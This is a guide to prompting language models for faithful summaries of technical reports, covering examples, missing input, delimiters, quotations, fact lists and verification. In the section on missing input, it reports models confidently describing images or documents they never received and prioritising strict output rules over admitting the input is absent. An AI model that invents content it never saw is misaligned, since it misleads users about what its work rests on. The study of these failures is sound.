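Correct examples can still make results worse. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), which studied other tasks, reports that how useful an example is depends on the other examples and the new input. The examples therefore need to be tested as a set.

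The prompt can use the same examples every time, or software can retrieve similar ones for each document, as Van Veen and Golchini and their colleagues did. A fixed set is usually safer for technical summaries because one person can check three examples thoroughly, while retrieval may draw on hundreds that nobody has checked. Facts copied from an example are also harder to notice when the example resembles the new document. If both describe battery tests, "48 cells" will look plausible in the new summary even if it came from the example.

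The order of the examples seems to matter less than it used to. In older experiments on reasoning, rearranging the examples could change accuracy by about 15 percentage points. With the long-context model in *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, average overlap scores for summaries were 0.310 with the examples in random order, 0.307 with the most similar examples first and 0.309 with them last.

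The position of the whole block of examples had a larger effect. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved the same five examples to different places in the prompt. With the small model Llama 3 3B, putting the examples at the start of the system prompt improved 49% of summaries on one set of news articles, compared with only 1% when the examples came after the article. The gap was much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter version. These results are also based on overlap scores, but putting the examples before the document takes no extra work.

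### A bad summary with its errors marked

A contrastive example shows the model a mistake next to the correct version. For the battery report, it could read:

> "The additive extends battery life" is wrong because it leaves out the temperature and the lack of effect at 45 °C. A correct summary is "The additive raised median life at 25 °C but had no effect at 45 °C."

Showing a faulty sentence with its correction may make an abstract instruction about scope easier to apply. But the model could imitate the faulty sentence, so that sentence should be short, clearly labelled and immediately followed by the correction.

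There is no good test of this method on summaries. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) describes a system for answering questions about images. The system collects a model's past mistakes and shows the model relevant ones, labelled as tricky examples, alongside correct examples. *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success* (2025), which covers reasoning tasks, uses wrong examples only to find more correct ones for the prompt. Labelled hallucinations improved a model judge in the experiment mentioned earlier, but that result may not carry over to writing summaries, which requires avoiding errors rather than recognising them. A contrastive example is worth trying when an instruction has failed to stop a recurring error.

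### Facts copied from the examples

The model can confuse facts from an example with facts from the new document because both are in its context window. Suppose the new report describes a coating but doesn't say how many cells the researchers tested. If the summary includes "in 48 cells", the number probably came from the first example in the prompt. A checker who compares the summary with the new report will mark the number as unsupported, but won't know that the prompt caused the error.

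None of the medical studies above reports how often this happens, but software can check for it by searching the summary for every number, name and technical term that appears in the examples but not in the new document. Any match is suspicious. The search should also cover rounded and calculated values, such as "10%" for the rise from 810 to 890, and numbers written as words.

The search works better if the examples contain distinctive values. "25 °C" could come from almost any laboratory report, but "813 cycles" is unlikely to appear by chance. You can make a value more distinctive by changing it, for example from 810 to 813, in both the example report and its summary, so that the summary stays faithful.

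Conclusions, like numbers, can leak from an example into summaries of other documents. To test for this, the prompt writer can change a result in both the example report and its summary, such as from "no effect" at 45 °C to "a shorter life". If summaries of other documents then start to mention shorter lives that those documents don't support, the example is influencing their content. Each version of the prompt needs several runs.

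Neither test will find every influence. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) showed that when a model refused to reveal a secret in its prompt, its other output still contained some information about the secret. That experiment was about privacy and doesn't show that such traces cause errors in summaries.

### Examples that contain unsupported statements

Many existing summaries by experts say more than the document does, which can make them poor examples. Hegselmann and colleagues found 286 unsupported or contradicted statements in 100 summaries by doctors. Most were probably not mistakes by the doctors, who knew the patients and had the full record, while the researchers compared each summary with only one section of the notes. But pairing a document with such a summary in the prompt shows the model that a summary may contain facts from outside the document.

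The same thing happens in radiology. *Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the Van Veen study, notes that radiologists' summaries sometimes refer to previous scans that the model never received. Technical writing has the problem too. In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023), human-written summaries of computer code were notably less consistent with their sources than GPT-4's, and unsupported additions were especially common.

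The prompt writer should check each example claim by claim against the exact source text that will appear in the prompt. If a sentence lacks support, the writer can delete it or add the missing source passage to the example document. In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, two experts needed about 18 minutes to check each doctor's summary. At that rate, five examples would take about an hour and a half. A second checker is useful because the two experts independently marked only about half of the errors they finally agreed on.

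### Long examples

A demonstration includes the source document as well as the summary, so it can take up a lot of the context window. Five reports of 10,000 words each would use nearly 70,000 tokens before the new report is added. A smaller model or an application with its own limit may cut off part of the text.

The prompt writer should check that the complete prompt fits in the model's context window by counting its tokens with the longest expected document included, leaving room for the summary. The writer can also ask the model to quote the last sentence of the new document. If it can't, that sentence may have been cut off.

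Long examples can cause problems even when the whole prompt fits in the context window. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, some of the smaller open models began to copy or repeat text. ChatGLM summarised all 100 ultrasound reports without examples, but with three examples it produced no summary for 15 of them, mostly because it copied part of the prompt instead. The commercial models did not have this problem. A more capable model might still make more mistakes when the prompt is full of other reports, so the comparison with the zero-shot prompt should include the longest documents.

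The simplest approach is to use excerpts as examples. One page of a report, paired with a summary of that page, can show the model how to include a null result and note missing information. The model may also imitate the length of that short summary, so the instructions should state how long the summary of a full report should be.

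## Place the document and the instructions in the prompt

Even a well-written instruction doesn't help if the document never reached the model. An upload can fail, an application can cut a long file to fit its limit, and a scanned PDF may contain only images of pages, with no text to extract. The model often gets no error message, just the request and perhaps a filename such as "battery_test.pdf". It can still write a plausible summary because its training data included many similar reports.

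### Invented answers about missing input

Most published tests concern missing images. The main source is OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI deleted every image from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and counted how often a model answered as if it had seen the chart. The older model o3 did so 87% of the time and GPT-5 with reasoning 9%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task, so the test closely resembled its training.

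Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the rates under strict and lenient rules for the format of the answer:

| Format rules | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

The strict rule "Only output an integer" leaves no room to report that the chart is missing. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 prioritized such rules over declining to answer, much as most models did with Usman's required fields. "Output only the summary" creates the same conflict, so a prompt with that wording needs an exception for a missing document. Strict output rules explain only part of the problem, because GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules.

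In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories without supplying any images. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions of a kind often used in model evaluations, the rate for most models rose to 90–100%. They also repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a scan or photograph that did not exist, and its most common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack.

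Prompt wording can change this behaviour. GPT-5.1 answered fewer questions correctly when the prompt stated that there was no image and asked for a guess than when the prompt did not mention that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues interpret this as the model responding more cautiously. Their comparison suggests that a prompt should mention that input may be missing, although they did not test an instruction to report missing input.

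There is less evidence about missing text. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, describes an Anthropic test of 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders, such as a template where the software never inserted the report. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 avoided inventing the missing content in 91.8% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview in 93.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that newer model as less likely to hallucinate inputs than its predecessors. These models usually notice a missing document, but not reliably enough for an application that processes thousands of files unattended.

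### Checks in software and in the prompt

The most reliable check happens before the model runs. Software can count the pages and characters it extracted, compare the counts with the original file, and stop if the text is empty or much too short. Research on images also supports a check outside the model. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque et al., 2026) found that 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence at rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. A separate program that compared the question with the image, and withheld answers when the two didn't match, cut the rate to 7.5%.

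Partial losses are harder to notice than empty files. The previous section suggested asking the model to quote the document's last sentence, but a model can pass that test even if ten pages are missing from the middle. In *Absence Bench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a text and a copy with parts removed, then asked what was missing. Willison (2025) reproduces scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash that range from 95.4 for number sequences to 30.9 for proposed changes to software code. A model that has trouble finding a gap when it has the original will probably do worse without it. Newer models may well do better, but counting the pages with software is easy and doesn't depend on the model.

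The software can find gaps anywhere in the text by adding a random code at the end of each section and asking the model to list the codes. The codes need to be random because a model could complete a sequence such as "section 1, section 2, section 3" without having received section 2.

The prompt should still tell the model what to do when it notices a problem:

> If the report is missing, cut off or unreadable, describe the problem and do not write a summary. If the text refers to a table or figure that you cannot see, name it and continue with the rest.

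The second sentence covers a common problem with PDF files. A report might give its results at 45 °C only in a table inserted as a picture. Text extraction then keeps the sentence "Table 2 shows the effect of temperature" but loses the table. If the prompt asks for the result at each temperature, the model may guess the missing ones.

You can test this instruction by running the finished prompt once with no document and once with half of one. Asadi and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for images: if a system's answers hardly change when the image is removed, it wasn't using the image. If the prompt produces a summary when there is no document, it needs to be fixed before anyone uses it on real files.

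Testing the prompt with the wrong document is also useful. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained a model to refuse questions when the image was blank or unrelated. The trained model stopped answering about blank images, but it still sometimes answered when given a different image of the right kind. It also declined some valid images. Similarly, someone might upload last month's test report, which has the same headings as this month's, and get a faithful summary of the wrong file. Putting the document's title, date and reference number at the top of the summary lets the reader notice the mistake, provided the instructions don't contain those details for the model to copy.

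### Whole documents and separate sections

If the document fits in the context window, the simplest choice is to supply the whole text, which also keeps each finding in the same prompt as its conditions. But errors seem to increase with length. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured how often models fabricated answers to questions about supplied documents. According to learncodecamp, a programming site, the best model did so 1.19% of the time with a context of about 32,000 tokens, and no model stayed below 10% with 200,000 tokens. The pattern may differ for summaries, but Vectara's hallucination rates also tended to rise with the length of the article.

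Splitting the document gives the model less text at a time, but it can separate a result from the conditions under which it holds. Suppose the battery report ran to 60 pages, with the temperatures in section 2 and the results in section 5. If the model receives only section 5, its input won't show that the gain occurred at 25 °C. Each part should begin with the title, test conditions, definitions and units that apply to the whole report, and the prompt should identify the part.

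A not-reported rule also needs adjusting when sections are summarized separately. If section 5 contains no safety results, the model will correctly write "Safety: not reported" for it, even if section 7 covers safety in detail. That line could then end up in the combined summary. One solution is to use "not in this section" in the section summaries and allow "not reported" in the combined summary only if every section lacks the item.

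When a model combines section summaries into a final summary, it can't recover a condition that a section summary dropped. If each step keeps a condition 90% of the time, independently of the other, only 81% of conditions will survive both. An invented statement in a section summary also becomes part of the source for the final one, so even a perfectly faithful model could repeat it. Checkers should compare the final summary with the original document, since comparing it with the section summaries would miss both kinds of error.

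Another method is to supply the whole document each time but ask about one section per request. Conditions stated in other sections stay available to the model, and each output is short. This takes more compute because the model has to process the document repeatedly, and it doesn't reduce errors caused by long inputs.

If a report fits comfortably in the context window, it makes sense to start with the whole text and split it only if checks find more errors or omissions in summaries of the longer documents.

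### Order, delimiters and tables

Instructions can go before the document, after it or in both places. Most language models process each token using only the tokens before it, so instructions at the start can influence how the model processes the document, while instructions at the end are closest to where the summary begins. For a long report, putting the full instructions first and a reminder of one or two sentences last provides both advantages.

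The reminder can also reveal truncation. If an application cuts off the end of an overlong prompt, the reminder is lost along with the document's last pages. If the reminder asks for something distinctive, such as a closing line with the report's reference number, the user can notice the loss because that line will be missing from the summary.

Delimiters are marks that show where the document begins and ends. They matter in technical work because manuals and test procedures are full of commands, and a model could mistake "Replace the cell and repeat the test" for an instruction to itself. Plain marker lines are enough:

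> Summarise the report between the marker lines. Use only what it states.
>
> REPORT START
>
> (text of the report)
>
> REPORT END
>
> Summarise the report above. Keep the conditions of each result, and end with the report's reference number.

Markers also make it easy for software to confirm that there is text between them and that it has replaced the placeholder.

Tables need more preparation than ordinary text. Suppose the battery report gave its results in this invented table:

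| Temperature | Cells | Median cycles without additive | Median cycles with additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 48 | 810 | 890 |
| 45 °C | 12 | 640 | 640 |

Text extraction might read it column by column and produce "25 45 48 12 810 640 890 640". All the numbers are present, so a character count would find nothing wrong, but the model has to guess which of them belong together. It could easily write that 48 cells lasted 640 cycles. Rewriting each row as a sentence removes the guesswork:

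> Among 48 cells at 25 °C, median life was 810 cycles without the additive and 890 cycles with it. Among 12 cells at 45 °C, median life was 640 cycles both with and without the additive.

This is practical for a few important tables. Software can split longer tables into parts, keeping the rows and columns and repeating the headings at the top of each part. A table often gives its units only once, in a heading such as "Pressure (kPa)" or a note such as "all values in thousands". If a page break or a split separates the unit from the numbers, the model may fill in a familiar unit. The prompt can tell the model to copy units exactly and convert nothing, since readers can convert values themselves, and to write "unit not given" when it can't find one.

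### Position in the source and in the summary

A passage's position in a long document can affect how well a summary represents it. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) studied inputs made up of several documents and found that summaries were less faithful to the documents in the middle. The pattern appeared in two representative models on two collections of documents. Earlier work had found that models make less use of information from the middle of a long input.

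The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones differ widely on related tasks. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, has 204 questions that test whether models fabricate evidence for a metric that the document doesn't contain. It places source text at the beginning, middle and end of the context window. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%, but these averages don't show whether models still did worst with text in the middle.

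The middle of a research paper or test report tends to contain the methods and detailed results, including many of the conditions that a summary should keep. The prompt can name the sections that the summary must cover. As with a list of fields, the prompt should also allow an empty answer, such as "no result in this section".

Anyone can measure the effect on their own documents by recording the source page of each missing or distorted fact during claim-level checking. If the errors cluster in the middle pages, moving a key section to the start or end of the input and repeating the test will show whether position was the cause. If the section is instead unusually complicated, its errors will move with it.

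*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* found that the final part of a summary is usually the least faithful. Many templates end with "Limitations" or "Safety", which puts the items with the most serious consequences where the model is most likely to make a mistake. It is easy to move those headings up or to generate a long summary in several shorter pieces, but neither change has been tested directly on technical documents. If a checker has time for only part of a summary, the end is a good place to look.

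### Repeated sentences from yeast research

Some prompts repeat part of the document in the hope that the model will attend more to it. Jaaouine and King tested this in 2025 on eight abstracts from yeast biotechnology, each between 119 and 228 words long. Six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters summarised every abstract with each of seven prompts, producing 336 summaries.

The baseline prompt was "Summarise:" followed by the abstract. One alternative asked for a concise abstract, and another added five named sections, from "Background" to "Conclusion". The other four used the baseline prompt and then repeated one or two sentences from the abstract. These were either "key" sentences, which software selected for their similarity to the words "result", "method" and "conclusion", or random ones from the rest.

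Six overlap metrics compared each summary with its abstract. The table shows the average over all the metrics, models and abstracts:

| Prompt | Mean overlap score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.545 |
| Concise abstract | 0.505 |
| Concise abstract with named sections | 0.576 |
| One key sentence repeated | 0.594 |
| Two key sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| One random sentence repeated | 0.646 |
| Two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

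Repeating sentences significantly raised the ROUGE scores. The gain from named sections was not significant on any metric by the study's main standard. The plain request for a concise abstract significantly lowered the three scores meant to measure similarity of meaning.

Jaaouine and King present these results as evidence that prompting can reduce hallucinations, but no person checked the summaries for errors. The scores show only closer wording, which copying alone could produce. The models could write up to 300 tokens, or about 225 words, which was enough to reproduce seven of the eight abstracts in full.

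Emphasis on important content is unlikely to have caused the improvement, because repeating random sentences worked better than repeating key ones. This was true even when the researchers compared the summaries with the two key sentences alone. The average score on that comparison was 0.363 for the baseline, 0.411 when the prompt repeated those two sentences, and 0.502 when it repeated two others. More likely, the extra text led the models to copy more or write more, whatever it contained. Jaaouine and King also acknowledge that the repeated sentences varied in length, which may have affected the scores.

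The study assumes that the abstracts were not in the models' training data. This is doubtful, since all eight papers were freely available online and seven appeared between 2012 and 2022, before the release of any of the six models. A model trained on an abstract may reproduce it more easily, and its outside knowledge will often agree with the text. The comparison between prompts is still fair in one respect, because every prompt used the same abstracts. But the results may not carry over to an unpublished engineering report, which would not be in the training data.

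So there is no good reason to repeat sentences from the document, least of all random ones. Repeating "The additive raised median life from 810 to 890 charge cycles", for example, could do harm by making the positive result more prominent than the lack of effect at 45 °C.

### Highlighted passages in discharge notes

Marking important passages in place is a more promising way to direct the model to them. *Improving Large Language Models’ Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* (Koohi Habibi Dehkordi, Perl and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 15 randomly selected hospital discharge notes from heart patients, averaging 320 words each. Software searched each note for terms from a specialised cardiology vocabulary and used HTML to give them a blue background.

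GPT-4o then summarised each note with and without the highlights. Both prompts requested "a short structured summary", but the prompt for the highlighted notes also included an instruction to focus on the highlighted information, so the experiment tests the highlights and the instruction together. A doctoral student in computer science, working under an experienced supervisor, listed the important items in each note, counted how many appeared in each summary, and looked for false statements.

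| Measure | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of important items included | 88% | 96% |
| False items | 3 of 795 | 2 of 870 |
| Misleading or redundant headings | 30 | 4 |
| Items under the wrong heading | 8 | 2 |

The main benefit was fewer omissions, which fell from 62 to 21 out of 513 items across the 15 notes. The highlighted version was more complete for 13 notes and tied for the other two, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Length doesn't explain it either, since both sets of summaries were on average a little over a fifth shorter than the notes.

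The experiment was too small to show whether highlighting reduces hallucinations. The difference was only one false item (three against two), and Koohi Habibi Dehkordi and colleagues calculate that a proper test would need nearly 50 times as many items. The errors they found were small changes that highlighting would not obviously prevent. In one, the note gave two possible explanations for a finding, joined by "or", but the summary joined them with "and", so an uncertain diagnosis became a claim that the patient had both conditions.

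The gain in completeness may also be larger than an ordinary user would get. The evaluator had helped develop the highlighting method, and the paper doesn't describe any attempt to hide which summaries came from highlighted notes. The summaries were also nearly as long as the notes. If a 60-page report had to be summarized in one page, highlighting everything important would mark far more text than the model could include.

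For a technical report, a person or a program could mark the main results, their conditions and the limitations. Marks made by someone who wants to promote a finding could produce a biased summary, and a model that focuses on marked text may neglect an important exception elsewhere. The instruction should cover that case:

> Include every passage marked KEY. Also include any unmarked result that limits or contradicts a marked one.

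## Split the work into extracting, drafting and checking

In the experiment on discharge notes, software marked the important passages, but a prompt can also ask the model to find them. The model then copies out evidence, drafts a summary from it and checks the draft against the document. These steps leave a record that software or a person can inspect. They also give the model more chances to drop a condition or add an error, and every extra model call (one request and its response) takes time and money.

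### Quotations before the summary

According to *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, summaries that paraphrase are more prone to hallucination than those made up of the source's own sentences. Quotation-first prompting uses copying to collect the evidence and allows paraphrase only afterwards:

1. The model copies out the relevant passages word for word.
2. Software confirms that each passage occurs in the document.
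3. The model writes a summary using only those passages.

A single call can cover both of the model's steps. With two calls, software can reject an altered quotation before the model builds on it. For the battery report, the prompt could read:

> Copy, word for word, every passage of the report that gives a result, including the sentences that state its conditions. If there are none, write "no passage found". Then write a summary that uses only the copied passages.

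*ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system that answers questions about research papers with quotations, uses similar rules in its prompts. The prompts forbid paraphrase, ask for complete sentences or paragraphs, and allow an empty answer. One version asks for everything a researcher would highlight to justify the answer.

The table shows two invented runs on the battery report:

| Copied passages | Summary |
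|---|---|
| "We tested 48 battery cells at 25 °C. The additive raised median life from 810 to 890 charge cycles. In 12 cells at 45 °C, it had no effect." | In 48 cells at 25 °C, the additive raised median life from 810 to 890 cycles. In 12 cells at 45 °C, it had no effect. |
| "The additive raised median life from 810 to 890 charge cycles." | The additive raised median battery life by about 10%. |

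The summary in the lower run overgeneralises, even though it follows from an exact quotation. Searching the report for the quotation wouldn't reveal the error, and neither would comparing the summary with the quotation alone. The model left out the temperature when it copied the sentence, and the drafting step couldn't restore it because the prompt forbade using anything except the quotation. The final check therefore has to use the whole report. Quoting only the fragment "it had no effect" would cause the same kind of problem, because the resulting summary would contradict the result at 25 °C.

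Quoting protects a qualifier that is inside the quoted sentence. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), a paper on how chat systems store long conversations, gives the example of a user who asks a programming assistant to "use type hints everywhere". A summary of the conversation lost "everywhere", while a stored quotation kept it. This is a single illustrative case, and the whole request fitted in one sentence. In a technical report, the conditions on a result are often several pages away from it, so a quotation of the result can leave them out.

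But in one test on summaries, extracting important sentences first did not improve faithfulness. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared eight prompting methods with a plain request, using GPT-4.1 and 100 documents from each of eight collections, including scientific papers and tables. In one method, the model picked out the important sentences and then used them to help write a summary. Two doctoral students rated five of the systems, including this method and the plain request, from 1 to 5. The extraction method had the lowest rating for faithfulness (3.98) and only 2.77 for completeness, although it did well on conciseness (4.42).

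A study example about cutting vegetables into sticks shows how such methods fail. The extraction method omitted the final cutting step. Another method summarised the text in chunks and merged the results. The source recommended pieces of 2–3 inches for cooking and allowed longer ones for eating raw, but the merged summary gave the cooking length for all pieces. This is the same kind of error as applying the result at 25 °C to all temperatures.

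### A list of facts before the summary

Instead of quotations, the model can list atomic facts, meaning statements that each express one idea, and then draft from the list. A short statement easily loses its conditions. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, address this by storing each fact with the minimum context needed to understand it. The battery report would become:

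| Statement | Context |
|---|---|
| The additive raised median life from 810 to 890 charge cycles | 48 cells at 25 °C |
| The additive had no effect | 12 cells at 45 °C |

Their system, FRAME, summarises meeting transcripts with GPT-4o in four stages:

1. Extract the facts and check them against the transcript.
2. Score each fact for relevance, discard the less relevant ones and merge duplicates.
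3. Arrange the remaining facts in an outline.
4. Write the summary from the outline, review it and revise it if the review finds too many errors.

About 5% of the extracted facts needed correction. A model judge scored hallucination on a five-point scale where lower is better, and the score fell from 3 to 1 on one collection of meetings and from 4 to 1 on another. The system also filters, plans and reviews, so these large improvements can't be attributed to the fact list alone. The judge was GPT-4o, which also wrote the summaries.

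Two of FRAME's choices would be risky for technical reports. It keeps only about 40% of the facts on average, so it could drop a limitation that scores low for relevance. Its extraction prompt also filters out hedged statements such as "Maybe we should...". These may be noise in a meeting, but a technical summary should report a finding such as "the additive may reduce swelling" and keep the "may". In some of the clinical-note experiments described in the next section, adding a fact-extraction step made errors more common.

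The best evidence on recent models comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested a simpler version. Each model listed the three to five most important claims in the document, identified the evidence for each, and wrote the summary from that list. People compared the results with human-written summaries of the same 120 documents, which included scientific papers and EU laws. The table shows how often the human summary won, averaged over five models, so lower is better for the models.

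| Prompt | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 74% | 75% | 53% |
| Detailed instructions | 68% | 71% | 49% |
| Detailed instructions, claims listed first | 65% | 66% | 54% |
| Detailed instructions, then self-correction | 64% | 69% | 56% |

Listing the claims first made the models slightly more competitive on faithfulness and informativeness but less competitive on conciseness. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures, and a difference of three percentage points on 120 documents could easily be due to chance. Replacing the one-sentence request with detailed instructions improved faithfulness more, by six points, without any extra steps, so it makes sense to improve the instructions before adding a list of claims.

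### A source passage for each sentence

A prompt can also ask the model to cite the passage that supports each sentence of its summary. The sentences of the document need numbers, which software can add. A cited summary of the battery report would be:

> In 48 cells at 25 °C, the additive raised median life from 810 to 890 cycles (sentences 1 and 2). In 12 cells at 45 °C, it had no effect (sentence 3).

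The citation for the gain has to include sentence 1, because sentence 2 doesn't mention the temperature. A sentence with nothing in the source to cite, such as one about safety, should not be in the summary.

The model can also cite the wrong sentence. *LaMSUM* (2024), which builds summaries from sentences in reports of harassment, found that asking a model for sentence numbers alone could cause hallucination, and recommends having it output the text instead. If a citation has both a number and a short quotation, software can check that the two match:

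> After each sentence of the summary, give the number of each supporting sentence and copy its first six words.

Software can also search for citations after the model has written the draft. *PublicHearingBR* (2024), on summaries of public hearings in Brazil, splits each speaker's words into chunks of five sentences. For every opinion in the summary, software finds the four chunks closest in meaning, and a model decides whether the opinion follows from them. The model therefore doesn't have to reread a long transcript for every check. But a search for text similar to "The additive extends battery life" might return only the positive result, so the checker would not receive the one at 45 °C.

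Yuan and Zhang tested cited summaries as one of eight methods, but their results are weak evidence about faithfulness. They used two automatic scores, AlignScore and SummaC, which come from small models trained to estimate whether a source supports a text. On scientific papers, the AlignScore for cited summaries fell from 60 with no examples in the prompt to 6 with two, while the SummaC score rose from 32 to 42. Such a large fall in one score alongside a rise in the other suggests a fault in the scoring. The AlignScore and SummaC figures for step-by-step reasoning are also identical in the tables for prompts with no examples and prompts with two.

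Citations are still worth requesting when someone will check the summary, because they show where to look. We can't tell from these scores whether requesting citations makes the model more faithful.

### Step-by-step reasoning

A prompt can ask the model to reason before it writes, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. Many recent models are also trained to reason before answering by default. Neither approach has reliably made summaries more faithful.

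The wording of a request for reasoning probably matters. In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, the general instruction to work step by step had no significant overall effect on overgeneralisation. The claim list that Liu and colleagues tested is also a form of chain-of-thought prompting, but it specifies exactly what the model should work out, and it may have helped a little.

The cleanest test of built-in reasoning is to vary its amount within one model, as Yuan and Zhang did with GPT-5 on instructional articles, scientific papers and tables. As they raised the reasoning setting from minimal to high, both automatic faithfulness scores fell, while overlap with the reference summaries stayed about the same. They suggest that the model "over-thinks" the source and fills gaps that don't exist.

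They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with three limits on its reasoning:

| Limit on reasoning, in tokens | Papers, SummaC | Papers, AlignScore | Tables, SummaC | Tables, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

For the papers, SummaC was highest but AlignScore was lowest with the most reasoning. The GPT-5 result is a reason to test lower reasoning settings, but given the other problems with AlignScore in this study, it doesn't establish that reasoning causes hallucinations.

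The human ratings seem to show the opposite, since the students rated GPT-5 at a medium setting highest for faithfulness, at 4.42. But the other systems all used GPT-4.1, an older model, so the advantage may come from the model rather than its reasoning.

*Reasoning or Not?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models at summarizing chats, Chinese customer service dialogues and meetings. The most closely matched pair was DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share an underlying model. On short chats, R1 scored 43.9 and V3 scored 47.2 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The reasoning models also scored lower in most of the other comparisons. Jin and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are often wordier and prone to factual inconsistencies, but the overlap scores support the conclusion about wordiness better than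 the one about facts.

On Vectara's leaderboard, DeepSeek-R1 had a hallucination rate above 10%, while the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 was close to the best model's 3.3%. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

Results from other tasks are mixed, and they don't measure faithfulness in summaries:

- In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions it could answer by reading the context carefully. On questions about what would happen next, the rate rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern.
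- In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), reasoning corrected 12.3% of a small Qwen3 model's answers to trivia questions and spoiled 5.4%.
- In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026), the share of references that the researchers could verify rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort.

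Sensible reasoning also doesn't guarantee a faithful summary. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified 5,640 pieces of reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and one of its categories is reasoning in which the model aims to be faithful but produces an unfaithful output. Someone checking a summary should therefore compare it with the document, even if the model's reasoning looks right.

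### Three ways to check a draft

The simplest check is a second pass over the whole summary:

1. Draft the summary (one call).
2. Give the model the document and the draft, and ask it to find errors and omissions and write a corrected version (one call).

This takes two calls, or three if the model lists the errors in one call and revises in another.

Chain-of-verification has the model write its own checking questions:

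1. Draft the summary (one call).
2. Write *q* questions that would reveal errors in the draft (one call).
3. Answer each question from the document, without showing the draft (*q* calls).
4. Revise the draft where the answers disagree with it (one call).

The total is *q* + 3 calls. The model answers the questions without seeing the draft so that it can't simply repeat the draft's mistake. The questions should be neutral. Asking "Why does the additive slow the breakdown of the electrolyte?" assumes that it does and could lead the model to invent an explanation, whereas "Does the report give a mechanism?" allows the answer "no". Questions based only on the draft will miss whatever the draft left out, so some should come from a list of required facts, such as the results at each temperature.

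Claim-by-claim criticism checks the statements directly:

1. Draft the summary (one call).
2. Split it into *n* claims (one call).
3. Compare each claim with the document and write a criticism of any that lack support (*n* calls).
4. Revise the summary using those criticisms (one call).

This takes *n* + 3 calls, or *n* + 2 if software treats each sentence as a claim. The faulty summary of the battery report has six claims in three sentences. The table compares the cost of checking it:

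| Method | Calls for the faulty battery summary |
|---|---|
| Second pass | 2 or 3 |
| Chain-of-verification with six questions | 9 |
| Claim-by-claim criticism | 9 |
| Sentence-by-sentence criticism | 5 |

Token use rises quickly with document length because each checking call has to include the source text again. Checking 60 claims against a 10,000-word report requires processing about 800,000 tokens. Checking several claims in one call would use fewer tokens, but the checks would no longer be independent.

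### Factored Verification

*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) is the best-documented early test of claim-by-claim criticism on scientific text. They worked at Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, and used models that are now long out of date.

They began with detection. A model split each summary into claims and gave every claim a probability of being correct. Multiplying these probabilities gave a score for the whole summary:

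> P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

A low score marked the summary as hallucinated. The formula assumes that errors in different claims are independent, and it gives lower scores to summaries with more claims. Ten claims that each have a 95% chance of being correct give a score of only 60%.

George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with an accurate summary and one containing a subtle hallucination. Guessing would be right about half the time. With GPT-4, the method was right 76.2% of the time, barely better than the 75.5% from a single prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Checking the claims separately helped ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) much more, raising its accuracy to 71.2% from the 63.3% it reached when it listed and checked all the claims in one response.

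They then turned to summaries of academic papers. For each of 200 research questions, a model received eight abstracts and wrote a summary with citations. To reduce the number of calls, the checker treated each sentence as a single claim and received only the abstracts that the sentence cited. It wrote a criticism of every unsupported sentence, and the model revised its summary in response.

| Model | Hallucinations per summary, before | After | Summaries with a reported hallucination, before | After |
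|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 63.3% | 40.0% |
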